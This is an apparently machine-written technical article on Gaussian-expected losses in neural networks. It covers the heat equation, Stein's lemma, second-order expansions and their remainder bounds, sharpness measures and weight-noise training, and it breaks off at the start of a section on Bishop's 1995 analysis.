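# Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian-expected loss in the analysis of neural network robustness and generalisation

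## What it means to average a loss over Gaussian noise

The Gaussian-expected loss of a neural network is its average loss when random Gaussian noise is added to its inputs or weights. Averaging replaces the loss at each point with a weighted mean of the losses around it, in which nearer points count more. Mathematicians call this operation the Weierstrass transform, and its two-dimensional form is the Gaussian blur used in image processing. Machine learning researchers use it to prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same when its input changes slightly, to bound a network's error on unseen data, and to measure how sharply the loss curves around a trained set of weights.

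For small noise, the average exceeds the loss by roughly half the noise variance times the sum of the loss's second derivatives. Much of the literature relies on this approximation, but other results use exact properties of the average, which hold for noise of any size.

### Networks, losses and their derivatives

A neural network is a function f(x; w) of an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and of weights w, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss compares the output with the correct answer y and returns a single number, which is small when the two agree. In regression, the loss is often half the squared difference. In classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

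Training lowers the empirical loss, which is the average over the n examples in the training set. Performance in use depends on the population loss, which is the average over the distribution that produced those examples. The difference between the two is the usual measure of generalisation, and Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) seek to bound it in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*. A network that has memorised its training set can have an empirical loss near zero but a large population loss.

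Adversarial robustness concerns the input instead. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) describes adversarial perturbations as small changes to the input that lead to misclassification. An attacker chooses these changes deliberately, so a network that copes well with random noise can still fail. Certification means proving that no change to the input within a given distance, called the certified radius, alters the network's answer.

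Studies of robustness and generalisation both ask how the loss behaves near a given point. The point is an input for robustness and often a vector of weights for generalisation, because a solution whose loss changes little when its weights are perturbed is thought to depend less on chance features of the training sample. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so let v be the vector that receives the noise, d its number of coordinates, and L(v) the loss as a function of v alone.

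The gradient ∇L is the vector of the d first derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. The curvature of the loss along a unit vector u is uᵀHu. H has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The Hessian trace, also called the Laplacian of the loss and written ΔL, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The trace is a single number, while the full Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store.

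### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Isotropic Gaussian noise is a random vector U whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. It favours no direction, because its density depends only on the length of U. In high dimension that length is nearly constant, close to σ√d. The Gaussian-expected loss is

L_σ(v) = E[L(v + U)],

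where E denotes the average over U. The perturbation gap is L_σ(v) − L(v).

With input noise, the network receives x + U and its weights stay fixed. Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) train this way in *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, and also add noise to the targets y. Weight noise changes the network's weights to w + U and leaves the data unchanged. Zhang and colleagues study the average over weight noise, with the empirical loss as L.

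Noise in the weights and noise in the input have different effects, even on a single unit that applies a function to the sum wᵀx. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each weight adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ‖x‖ to the sum, while the same noise in each input coordinate adds noise of standard deviation σ‖w‖. For x = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, weight noise gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.5. *Closed Form for Some Gaussian Convolutions* (Mobahi, 2016) proves that averaging a function of wᵀx over weight noise is equivalent to averaging a function of one variable at noise level σ‖x‖.

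For many functions of one variable the average has an exact formula. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns s when s is positive and zero otherwise. Its Gaussian average is

sΦ(s/σ) + σφ(s/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The kink at zero has become a smooth bend, and the average at s = 0 is about 0.4σ rather than zero. A whole network seldom allows such a formula. The usual recourse, as Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, explain, is to draw samples of the noise, evaluate the function at each and take the mean. The sampling error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, provided that the loss has finite variance under the noise.

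### Convolution and the heat equation

Written as an integral, the average is

L_σ(v) = ∫ L(z) p_σ(z − v) dz, with p_σ(u) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2σ²).

Since p_σ(u) = p_σ(−u), the averaged loss is the convolution of the loss with a Gaussian density. Blondel and Roulet note that it can be read either as a weighted average of the loss around v or as the effect of adding noise to the loss's argument. The integral must exist, which is guaranteed if the loss is bounded or grows like a polynomial. If the loss grew like exp(v²), the average would be infinite once σ² reached ½.

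Now treat the variance as a time, t = σ². Differentiating the Gaussian density with respect to t gives p(‖u‖²/2t² − d/2t), and half of its Laplacian in u is the same expression. Carrying the derivatives under the integral sign yields

∂L_σ/∂t = ½ ΔL_σ, with L_σ = L at t = 0.

If the loss were an initial temperature distribution, the heat equation with rate one half would turn it into the Gaussian-expected loss at noise level σ after time σ². The scaling varies between papers. Campbell and colleagues use rate σ²/2 and stop at time one, while Mobahi (2016), in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion*, uses rate one and stops at time σ²/2. All three versions give the same averaged function.

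Because the variances of independent Gaussian noise add, averaging at noise level σ₁ and then at σ₂ has the same effect as averaging once at √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Averaging also removes fine detail faster than broad shape. It multiplies a wave sin(ωv) by exp(−ω²σ²/2), so at σ = 0.1 a wave with ω = 1 keeps 99.5% of its height, while one with ω = 30 keeps about 1%.

Mobahi built a training method on this property. It starts with enough smoothing to give the loss a simple shape, finds the minimum, and follows that minimum while σ shrinks to zero. On Ackley's function, a standard test problem whose number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables, enough smoothing removes all of them. For recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, the method needed approximations to the averaged loss, and the reported reduction of up to 25% in training time was preliminary. The exact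 identity guarantees only that the smoothed surface loses detail, and its minima may lie some distance from any good minimum of the original.

### A gradient without derivatives of the loss

In the integral above, v appears only inside the Gaussian density. One can therefore differentiate the average without differentiating the loss. The gradient of p_σ(z − v) with respect to v is p_σ(z − v)(z − v)/σ², and z − v is the noise U. Hence

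∇L_σ(v) = E[L(v + U) U] / σ².

This identity is known as Stein's lemma. One can estimate the gradient of the Gaussian-expected loss by drawing noise many times, multiplying the loss under each draw by the noise, averaging the products and dividing by σ². The derivative on the left exists even where L has a kink or a jump, as long as L grows slowly enough for the averages to be finite.

The alternative is to average the ordinary gradients, E[∇L(v + U)]. The two expressions agree for a differentiable loss of moderate growth, and Blondel and Roulet note that they also agree for the ReLU, which is not differentiable at one point. They disagree for a function that jumps, such as the step function, which is 0 for negative s and 1 otherwise. A count of classification errors is built from such steps. The step's ordinary derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the average of that derivative is also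 zero. But the smoothed step is Φ(s/σ), and Stein's lemma correctly gives its slope at s = 0 as 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 4 when σ = 0.1.

Sampling makes the gradient estimate noisy. Each draw contributes a term of size roughly |L|√d/σ, which can be much larger than the gradient when σ is small. Subtracting a constant from the loss leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged, because the noise has mean zero, and a well-chosen constant reduces the variance considerably. Because the estimate targets the gradient of L_σ, it is a biased estimate of ∇L.

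Evolution strategies apply this identity to weight noise. They perturb the weights many times, score each perturbed network, and move the weights along the average of score times noise. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the version for language models, which replaces the loss with a normalised reward and aims to raise its average. The procedure doesn't need backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of derivatives used in ordinary training. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied it to models with billions of weights.

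### The series in powers of the noise level

The link with second derivatives comes from a Taylor expansion:

L(v + U) = L(v) + ∇L·U + ½UᵀHU + cubic terms + quartic terms + …

Take the average term by term. The linear term vanishes because U has mean zero. In the quadratic term, the average of UᵢUⱼ is zero for two different coordinates and σ² for a coordinate with itself, so only the diagonal of H survives, and the term becomes σ²/2 times the Hessian trace. The cubic term vanishes, as does every odd term, because U and −U are equally likely and their contributions cancel. For the quartic term one needs the Gaussian moments E[Uᵢ⁴] = 3σ⁴ and E[Uᵢ²Uⱼ²] = σ⁴, and the sum comes to σ⁴/8 times the Laplacian applied twice. The result is

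L_σ = L + (σ²/2) ΔL + (σ⁴/8) Δ²L + (σ⁶/48) Δ³L + …

The heat equation gives the same series more directly. Each derivative with respect to t = σ² equals half a Laplacian, so the expansion in powers of t has coefficients (½)ᵏ/k!.

Stopping after the ΔL term gives the second-order approximation, and the remainder is the difference between the average and this approximation. Rothfuss and colleagues derive the second-order term assuming only that the noise has mean zero and covariance σ²I, so it also holds for non-Gaussian noise with that mean and covariance. The coefficient of the fourth-order term depends on the Gaussian moments, as do the heat equation and Stein's lemma in the forms given above.

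Polynomials are a good check on the series because they give it finitely many terms. Mobahi tabulates the exact averages, which are v² + σ² for v² and v⁴ + 6σ²v² + 3σ⁴ for v⁴. The Laplacian of v⁴ is 12v², and applying the Laplacian twice gives 24, so the series reproduces both corrections. At v = 0 the second derivative of v⁴ is zero, and the whole perturbation gap of 3σ⁴ comes from the remainder. For the sine, the series is infinite and sums to the sine times the exact damping factor exp(−σ²/2).

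The series is only formal and need not equal the true average. At s = 1 every derivative of the step function is zero, so the series reduces to 1, while the true average Φ(1/σ) is below 1 at every positive noise level. Guaranteeing that the series is accurate requires some control over how the derivatives change nearby. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026), for instance, bounds the remainder for losses whose Hessian changes at a limited rate.

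The odd terms do not vanish in a single draw. Away from a minimum, the linear term ∇L·U has size σ‖∇L‖, which for small σ is much larger than the curvature term of interest. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the loss at v + U and v − U for each draw, so that the odd terms cancel exactly within each pair.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example with more than one weight has two of them in sequence. The network multiplies its input by w and the result by a. With a single training example, input 1 and target 1, half the squared error is

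L(a, w) = ½(aw − 1)².

The loss is zero along the whole curve aw = 1. Pick a point on it and add independent noise σZ₁ to a and σZ₂ to w, where Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal. The error aw − 1 becomes

σ(wZ₁ + aZ₂) + σ²Z₁Z₂.

Square this, average and halve. The first part contributes ½σ²(a² + w²) and the product of the noises contributes ½σ⁴. The cross term contains an odd power of Z₁ or of Z₂ in each of its pieces, so it averages to zero. The exact Gaussian-expected loss on the curve is thus

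L_σ = ½σ²(a² + w²) + ½σ⁴.

The second derivative of L with respect to a is w², and with respect to w it is a², so the Hessian trace is a² + w². The second-order term of the series is therefore ½σ²(a² + w²). Applying the Laplacian again gives 4, so the fourth-order term is 4σ⁴/8 = ½σ⁴. All later terms are zero, so the series is exact.

With a = w = 1 and σ = 0.1, the second-order approximation is 0.01 and the exact average is 0.01005, so the error is about 0.5% of the exact average. The ratio of the error to the approximation grows with σ², and at σ = 1 the approximation is 1 while the exact average is 1.5.

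### Average curvature and greatest curvature

To second order, the perturbation gap under Gaussian noise depends on the Hessian only through its trace. For example, at a minimum of a loss with ten weights, the Hessian could have one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of zero, or ten eigenvalues of 1. The trace is 10 in both cases, so the second-order approximation to the gap is the same 5σ², although the steepest curvature differs by a factor of ten.

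Gaussian averaging can completely hide negative curvature. The saddle v₁² − v₂² curves up in one direction and down in the other, but its Hessian has zero trace, so averaging leaves it unchanged at every noise level. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cites earlier studies which found that the Hessian trace is almost always positive during training, which is why random weight noise raises the loss on average.

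*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compares two definitions of sharpness. In their simplest form, average-case sharpness is the mean rise in the loss when Gaussian noise is added to the weights, and worst-case sharpness is the greatest rise within a distance ρ of the weights. At a minimum of the loss, the worst-case rise is ½ρ²λ to second order, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. To the same order, a step of length ρ in a random direction raises the loss on average by only ½ρ² times the mean eigenvalue, which is the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights, d. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) starts from this average over random directions, though its formula omits the factor ½.

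In high dimension, the average increase in loss under Gaussian noise can be much smaller than the largest increase from a step of the same length. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights and its loss Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest equal to 0.01. The trace is about 200. Noise of level σ = 0.001 has a typical length of 0.1 and raises the loss by about 0.0001 on average. A step of length 0.1 along the steepest direction raises it by 0.5, about 5,000 times as much. A random direction in such a large space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the noise rarely moves the weights far along the steepest one. The same arithmetic applies to inputs, where an attacker can choose the direction. A small average increase in loss under input noise therefore does not by itself establish adversarial robustness.

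The two-weight network lets one see the individual directions. At a = w = 1 the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The steep direction changes both weights together, and the flat one raises one weight while it lowers the other, which keeps the product nearly constant. Four steps of equal length, 0.1 in each weight, give these losses:

| Weights after the step | Loss |
|---|---|
| a = 1.1, w = 1.1 | 0.02205 |
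| a = 0.9, w = 0.9 | 0.01805 |
| a = 1.1, w = 0.9 | 0.00005 |
| a = 0.9, w = 1.1 | 0.00005 |

The worst step of this length gives a loss more than twice the average, and two of the steps give almost no loss. The mean of the four losses is 0.01005, which is exactly the Gaussian average because the loss contains no power of either weight above the second and the four steps match the Gaussian moments that such a loss involves.

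In this example the trace equals the largest eigenvalue, because the other eigenvalue is zero. This is typical of a single training example that a network with one output fits perfectly, since the Hessian of the squared error is then the outer product of one gradient vector with itself and so has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. The two quantities can differ when the loss is averaged over a training set. Suppose one training example has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second, and another has the reverse. Each has trace 1 and largest eigenvalue 1. Their average has curvature ½ along both weights, so the trace is still 1 but the largest eigenvalue is ½.

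*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) analyses sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that lowers the loss at an unfavourable point near the current weights. If the method looks for that point separately for each example, it penalises the same quantity as random noise does, up to a constant factor, in the limit of small steps. If it looks for one point for the whole training set, using the worst direction gives a different penalty from averaging over random directions.

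## When the average is well described by second derivatives

The second-order approximation predicts the average loss over many noisy points from the loss and the Hessian trace at one point. It is accurate when the average exists, the loss has second derivatives, and the noise is small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes.

### Growth and smoothness

The function exp(‖v‖⁴) has derivatives of every order, yet it grows so fast that its average is infinite at every noise level. Lei, Pong and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Subdifferentially polynomially bounded functions and Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order optimization*, and prove that the average exists and has a continuous gradient whenever the slope of the function grows no faster than some power of ‖v‖. Networks built from the usual activation functions, such as the ReLU, tanh and the logistic function,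 meet this condition, and so does the sum of squared errors as a function of the weights. Applying cross-entropy to the network's output scores preserves the property, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to those scores has length at most √2.

If the loss has continuous second derivatives near v and grows slowly enough, the remainder shrinks faster than σ² as σ goes to zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, state the expansion assuming only that the function is twice continuously differentiable. A growth condition is also needed, because exp(‖v‖⁴) is smooth but its Gaussian average is infinite for every σ > 0.

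The second-derivative approximation is accurate in the limit as σ approaches zero. Whether σ = 0.01 is small enough for a particular network depends on how the curvature varies around the weights or the input.

### An exact formula for the perturbation gap

The heat equation gives the rate at which the average changes with the noise variance: half the Laplacian of the averaged loss. For a smooth loss, the Laplacian of the average equals the average of the Laplacian. So let Z be a vector of independent standard normal variables, and let

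T(s) = E[tr H(v + √s Z)]

be the Hessian trace averaged under noise of variance s. T(0) is the trace at v itself. Adding up the changes from variance zero to variance σ² gives

L_σ(v) − L(v) = ½ ∫₀^σ² T(s) ds.

The perturbation gap is exactly half the integral of the averaged trace over noise variances from 0 to σ².

The formula is a case of Price's theorem, which engineers have used since 1958 to compute averages of nonlinear functions of Gaussian variables. *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026), a paper on a model of disordered magnets, states the theorem for a Gaussian vector whose covariance C(t) changes smoothly with time. For each pair of coordinates i and j, the theorem multiplies the rate of change of C_ij by the average second derivative of the function in i and j. Half the sum of these products is the rate of change of the function's average.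 When C(t) = tI, only the terms with i = j remain, and the sum is the average trace of the Hessian.

Versions of the theorem differ in what they assume. The magnet paper assumes a function with bounded derivatives up to second order. *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (2026) assumes a twice continuously differentiable function whose gradient and Hessian have finite average size under the noise. Voigtlaender (2017), in *A general version of Price's theorem*, requires only moderate growth and interprets the second derivative in a generalised sense, so the function need not be differentiable and can have kinks and jumps.

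The second-order approximation replaces T(s) with T(0) throughout the integral. The remainder is therefore

½ ∫₀^σ² [T(s) − T(0)] ds.

If the averaged trace of the Hessian stays within 10% of its value at the centre for every variance up to σ², the remainder is at most 10% of the second-order term. Only the averaged trace has to stay nearly constant, not the whole Hessian. For example, the Hessian of v₁³ − 3v₁v₂² changes from point to point, but its trace is zero everywhere, so the approximation is exact.

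### Two bounds on the remainder

To bound the remainder in advance, one has to limit how fast the Hessian can change. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz Hessian:

‖H(v + u) − H(v)‖ ≤ ρ‖u‖,

where the norm on the left is the largest absolute eigenvalue and ρ is a constant. The trace is a sum of d eigenvalues, so a step u changes it by at most dρ‖u‖. Noise of variance s has average length at most √(sd). Hence T(s) differs from T(0) by at most ρd^(3/2)√s, and integrating gives

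|remainder| ≤ ⅓ ρ σ³ d^(3/2).

*On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (2018) proves the middle step of this argument, that smoothing changes the Hessian by at most order ρσ√d, plus a term that arises because the paper smooths an approximation of the function.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* reaches a slightly better constant, √3/6 or about 0.29, by bounding the error of each draw before averaging. Its assumption is weaker than a globally Lipschitz Hessian. For a given data sample, the loss must be twice differentiable near the final weights, and the error of the quadratic Taylor formula must be at most ρ‖u‖³/6 for the perturbations u being considered, where ρ may depend on the sample and the weights. If the Hessian is Lipschitz only in a neighbourhood, the bound covers only the draws that stay inside it, and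 the rest need a separate argument.

In high dimension, the radius of this neighbourhood must be much larger than σ. With 10,000 weights and σ = 0.001, a typical draw has length 0.1, so a neighbourhood of radius 0.05 would miss almost every draw. A radius of 0.11 would include all but a fraction below 10⁻²¹ of the draws. The loss outside must still grow slowly enough that the remaining draws have a negligible effect on the average.

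The second bound assumes more smoothness and gains a power of σ. Suppose the fourth derivative along any unit direction is at most L₃ in size, so that the error of the cubic Taylor formula is at most L₃‖u‖⁴/24. The cubic term itself averages to zero. The mean of ‖U‖⁴ is σ⁴d(d + 2), and so

|remainder| ≤ L₃ σ⁴ d(d + 2)/24.

Zhang and colleagues prove this with the slightly larger factor (d + 4)², assuming only that the third derivatives are Lipschitz.

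Neither bound can be improved in its powers of σ and d without further assumptions. The function ‖v‖³ satisfies the Taylor condition at v = 0 with ρ = 6, has zero Hessian there, and has a Gaussian average close to σ³d^(3/2) when d is large. For ‖v‖⁴, the constant L₃ is 24 and the average is σ⁴d(d + 2), which equals the fourth-derivative bound. The curvature of both functions grows at the same rate in every direction away from the centre.

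### Why the bounds are often far too large

A trained network rarely resembles these worst cases. If its loss depends on only 100 directions in a space of a million weights, noise in the other directions doesn't change the loss, and we can replace d with 100 in both bounds. This lowers the first bound by a factor of a million and the second by a factor of about a hundred million. Many real losses are nearly constant in that many directions, though they are rarely exactly constant.

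Zhang and colleagues estimated the trace from the loss under weight noise while fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, on small text-classification tasks. Their estimates were much smaller than the number of weights. This makes it implausible that every direction contributes at the largest rate found in any direction, as the bounds allow. But the estimates don't directly show how fast the trace changes, which the remainder depends on.

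The bounds also use the largest rate of change anywhere in the permitted region, even if the noise almost never reaches the point where it occurs. They add absolute values, so increases in curvature along some directions cannot offset decreases along others.

The RoBERTa-Large measurements used a noise level of 10⁻⁴. With d = 355 million, the fourth-derivative bound is then about 0.5 L₃. For a Hessian trace of 1,000, the second-order term would be 0.000005, so the bound would guarantee 10% accuracy only if L₃ were below about one millionth. The approximation may still be good at this noise level, and direct comparison with the Hessian, reported in a later section, is a better test than the bound.

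### A quadratic and a wave

A quadratic loss has a constant Hessian, so T(s) = T(0) and the approximation is exact at any noise level. In linear regression, for example, weight noise raises the half squared error, ½(wᵀx − y)², by exactly ½σ²‖x‖² on average.

The curvature of cos(k·v), where k is a fixed vector, changes over a definite distance, since the wave repeats every 2π/‖k‖ along k. At v = 0, the Gaussian average is exp(−σ²‖k‖²/2) and its second-order approximation is 1 − σ²‖k‖²/2. Both depend only on σ‖k‖, which is 2π times the ratio of the noise level σ to the wavelength.

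| σ‖k‖ | Exact average | Second-order approximation | Overestimate of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.135 | −1 | 131% |
| 3 | 0.011 | −3.5 | 355% |

At σ‖k‖ = 2 the approximation equals the cosine's minimum, −1, which could be the average only if every draw landed at the bottom of a trough. At σ‖k‖ = 3 it is below that minimum. The error arises because the approximation keeps the averaged trace at −‖k‖², whereas the trace in the integral formula is −‖k‖² exp(−s‖k‖²/2), which shrinks toward zero as s grows and the noise spreads over crests and troughs.

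The number of coordinates matters here only through ‖k‖. If k has a single nonzero entry equal to 1, a noise level of 0.1 is small in any dimension. If k has 10,000 entries equal to 1, then ‖k‖ = 100 and the noise level has to be well below 0.01 to count as small.

A single wave also shows how loose the fourth-derivative bound can be. For the cosine, L₃ = ‖k‖⁴, and for small noise the true remainder is about σ⁴‖k‖⁴/8. The bound is larger by a factor of d(d + 2)/3, which is 1 in one dimension but 334,000 in 1,000 dimensions.

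### Kinks

The ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of its kink and undefined at the kink. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ raises its value at the kink from 0 to σ/√(2π), about 0.399σ, so the increase is proportional to σ rather than σ². At σ = 0.01 the increase is about 0.004, compared with 0.00005 for a quadratic with second derivative 1.

The integral formula still holds with the generalised derivative that Voigtlaender allows. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, so the second derivative is a spike of unit area. Its average under Gaussian noise of variance s is the noise density at zero, 1/√(2πs), and half the integral of this average from s = 0 to σ² is σ/√(2π). The average grows without limit as s goes to zero, so the approximation has no central value to use.

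If a function's slope is bounded, its Gaussian average can exceed it by at most an amount linear in σ. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) quotes the result that, for a convex function whose slope never exceeds G, the average lies between the function and the function plus Gσ√d. For the ReLU, G = 1 and d = 1, so the rise is at most σ, and the actual rise is 40% of that.

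A kink's effect on the average fades quickly with distance. On the flat side of the ReLU, the average is 0.083σ at a distance of σ from the kink and 0.0004σ at 3σ. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) uses this to extend the second-order expansion to ReLU networks. It divides the weight space into a finite number of regions on which the network is smooth. From a point inside one region, the probability that noise carries the weights into another falls exponentially as σ shrinks, while the loss grows at most polynomially.

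The argument holds when σ is small compared with the distance to the nearest kink, but a network with many ReLUs may have kinks very close together. Suppose a one-layer ReLU network approximates v²/2 over some interval with straight segments 0.001 long. At points well inside the interval, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 raises the network's average output above its noiseless output by σ²/2 to within 0.25%, as for the parabola itself. But the network's second derivative is zero except at the kinks, so the second-order approximation predicts no increase. The average depends on curvature at the scale of σ, which a Hessian computed at a point can miss completely.

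### Jumps

The 0-1 loss is 0 where the classifier is right and 1 where it is wrong, so it jumps at the boundary like the step function. Suppose the boundary is flat and the current point lies on the correct side at distance a. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary affects the loss, so the expected error rate is Φ(−a/σ). This is 2.3% at a distance of 2σ, 15.9% at σ, and 50% on the boundary. The second-order approximation, like the whole series, gives zero at every positive distance.

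The averaged trace is

a exp(−a²/2s) / (√(2π) s^(3/2)),

which goes to zero faster than any power of s as s shrinks. It reaches its peak when the noise level √s is about 0.58a. A point can therefore have vanishing derivatives of every order while lying close enough to the boundary for moderate noise to cause errors. The exact average Φ(−a/σ) takes this into account, and the certificates for image classifiers rely on such exact averages rather than on the Hessian.

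A practical test is to measure the gap at σ and again at 2σ. If the second-order term dominates at both levels, the gap quadruples. At a ReLU's kink it only doubles, and for the cosine it grows by a factor of 2.2 as σ‖k‖ goes from 1 to 2. A factor of four does not prove that the Hessian at the centre is the relevant curvature, since the network of short straight segments would pass the test even though its Hessian there is zero.

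### Checking a published fourth-order term

For smooth losses one can improve the approximation by adding the next term in the series. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, derive such a term for input noise, but their formula is wrong. They argue that, because the noise coordinates are independent, only fourth derivatives taken four times in the same coordinate survive the averaging. Their term is

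(σ⁴/24) Σᵢ ∂⁴L/∂vᵢ⁴.

Independence removes only the products in which some coordinate appears an odd number of times, so the mixed derivatives ∂⁴L/∂vᵢ²∂vⱼ² also contribute. The formula also leaves out the factor of 3 in the Gaussian mean of Uᵢ⁴. The correct term is the σ⁴Δ²L/8 of the series, which written out is

(σ⁴/8) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂⁴L/∂vᵢ²∂vⱼ².

In one dimension the published term is a third of the correct one. In higher dimensions it can be zero when the correct term is not. For v₁²v₂² at the origin, the average is exactly σ⁴, but the published formula gives zero because neither coordinate appears to the fourth power. The formula also omits the σ⁴ term in the two-weight network, which comes entirely from a mixed derivative. For ‖v‖⁴ the published term is too small by a factor of d + 2.

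The mistake carries over to the penalty that Rifai and colleagues derive for the squared error (F − y)², where F is the network's output. They give σ⁴/4 as the coefficient of the sum of the squared entries of F's Hessian. The correct coefficient is σ⁴/2, and the penalty should also include σ⁴/4 times the squared trace of the Hessian.

The correction does not affect their main argument, which depends on powers of σ. Ordinary input noise penalises the Hessian of F only at order σ⁴, so they propose penalising the gradient of F at noisy inputs, which penalises the Hessian at order σ². Their experiments don't use the faulty term either. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the plain network had a test error of 1.82%, input noise lowered it to 1.33%, and noise combined with a gradient penalty lowered it to 1.19%.

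### Weight noise in very wide networks

In a fixed network, a remainder of order σ⁴ is negligible for small enough σ, but it can become large when the network grows and σ stays the same. Orvieto and colleagues work this out exactly for a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. The output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over n training inputs.

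Add noise of level σ to every weight, with E₁ and E₂ standing for matrices of independent standard normal numbers. The output changes by

σ(W₂E₁ + E₂W₁)x + σ²E₂E₁x.

Squaring and averaging gives the exact gap

(σ²/2n) [‖W₂‖²‖X‖² + d₂‖W₁Xᵀ‖²] + (σ⁴/2n) d₁d₂‖X‖².

Here X is the matrix of training inputs, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, d₁ is the number of hidden units and d₂ is the number of outputs. The first part is the second-order term, and the second part is the remainder, which comes from the product of the two noises. With one input, one hidden unit and one output, this reduces to the earlier two-weight example.

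Under the usual initialisation, individual weights shrink as the layer widens, so ‖W₁‖² and ‖W₂‖² stay bounded, and so does the second-order term. But the remainder grows in proportion to d₁, because each hidden unit contributes its own product of noises. For one training example and one output, with ‖x‖, ‖W₂‖ and ‖W₁x‖ all equal to 1, the ratio of the remainder to the second-order term is σ²d₁/2. At σ = 0.05, this ratio is about 0.06 for 50 hidden units and 6.25 for 5,000. A typical second-layer weight in the wider network is about 0.014, so the noise is several times larger than the weights it perturbs.

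The fourth-derivative bound is loose even here. With a single input equal to 1, the network has 2d₁ weights and the bound is d₁ + 1 times the true remainder.

In this linear network the remainder does not depend on the weights, so it raises the expected loss by a constant and leaves its minimisers unchanged. Training with one noise draw per step causes the damage, because the products of noises make individual gradients vary more as the width grows. Orvieto and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a variance explosion.

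The remedy is to add noise to only one of the two layers at each step, chosen at random, with noise level √2 σ, so the product of the two layers' noises never appears. With the other layer fixed, the loss is quadratic in the perturbed weights, which makes the second-order formula exact. Each layer receives noise only half the time, but doubling the variance compensates for this, so the expected loss equals the original loss plus the second-order term above. With M layers, the noise level is √M σ.

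In an experiment on synthetic data, layer-wise noise and noise in all the weights at once both came close to minimising the loss with the second-order penalty when the linear network had 50 hidden units. With 300 hidden units, only layer-wise noise did. On 1,024 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, only layer-wise noise raised the test accuracy of a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units. The gains were smaller in convolutional networks. For a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, layer-wise noise added about 0.3 percentage points to a baseline of 94.4% over three runs, while noise in all the weights at once lowered accuracy for σ above 0.1. The ResNet18 gain is too small to settle much about generalisation, but the failure of full noise at large widths matches the exact calculation.

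### Sampling error away from a minimum

An accurate approximation can still be hard to use, because the average has to be estimated from a finite number of draws. Away from a minimum, most of the variation between draws at small σ comes from the gradient term ∇L·U, even though that term averages to zero. With N independent draws, it alone gives the estimated trace a relative standard error of

2‖∇L‖ / (σ √N tr H).

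Lowering σ makes the remainder smaller but this error larger.

In the RoBERTa-Large experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated the trace as 2/σ² times the absolute value of the measured gap, with σ = 10⁻⁴ and 100 draws. If the trace is 1,000 and the gradient has length 1, independent draws give a standard error twice as large as the trace. The gradient would have to be shorter than 0.05 for the standard error to fall below 10% of the trace. Taking the absolute value also biases the estimate upwards, because sampling errors no longer average out. This bias shrinks as training shortens the gradient, so the estimate can fall even when the trace stays the same.

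The pairing of U with −U that Zhang, Li and Ju use leaves only the variation in the curvature term, and the relative standard error of N pairs becomes

√2 ‖H‖ / (√N tr H),

where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This no longer depends on σ or on the gradient. If one positive eigenvalue makes up the whole trace, 100 pairs give an error of 14%. If 10,000 equal eigenvalues share it, the error is 0.14%.

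## Bishop's 1995 analysis of training with noisy inputs

By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that adding fresh random noise to the training inputs at every pass often reduces a network's errors on new data. To explain this, Bishop (1995) argued in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that, for small noise, the procedure gives the same network as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the squared gradient of the network's output. Penalties on squared derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisation and are used to favour smooth functions.

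For a linear network, training with noise and training with the penalty agree exactly. For curved functions, the penalty also smooths the network, but the amount of smoothing can differ from that produced by noise, even when the noise is very small.

### From noise to a penalty

Consider a network with a single output f(x) and a target t. Let ξ be the input noise, with mean zero and variance η² in every coordinate, so that Bishop's η is the noise level σ of the earlier sections. Training with noise minimises

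½ E[(f(x + ξ) − t)²],

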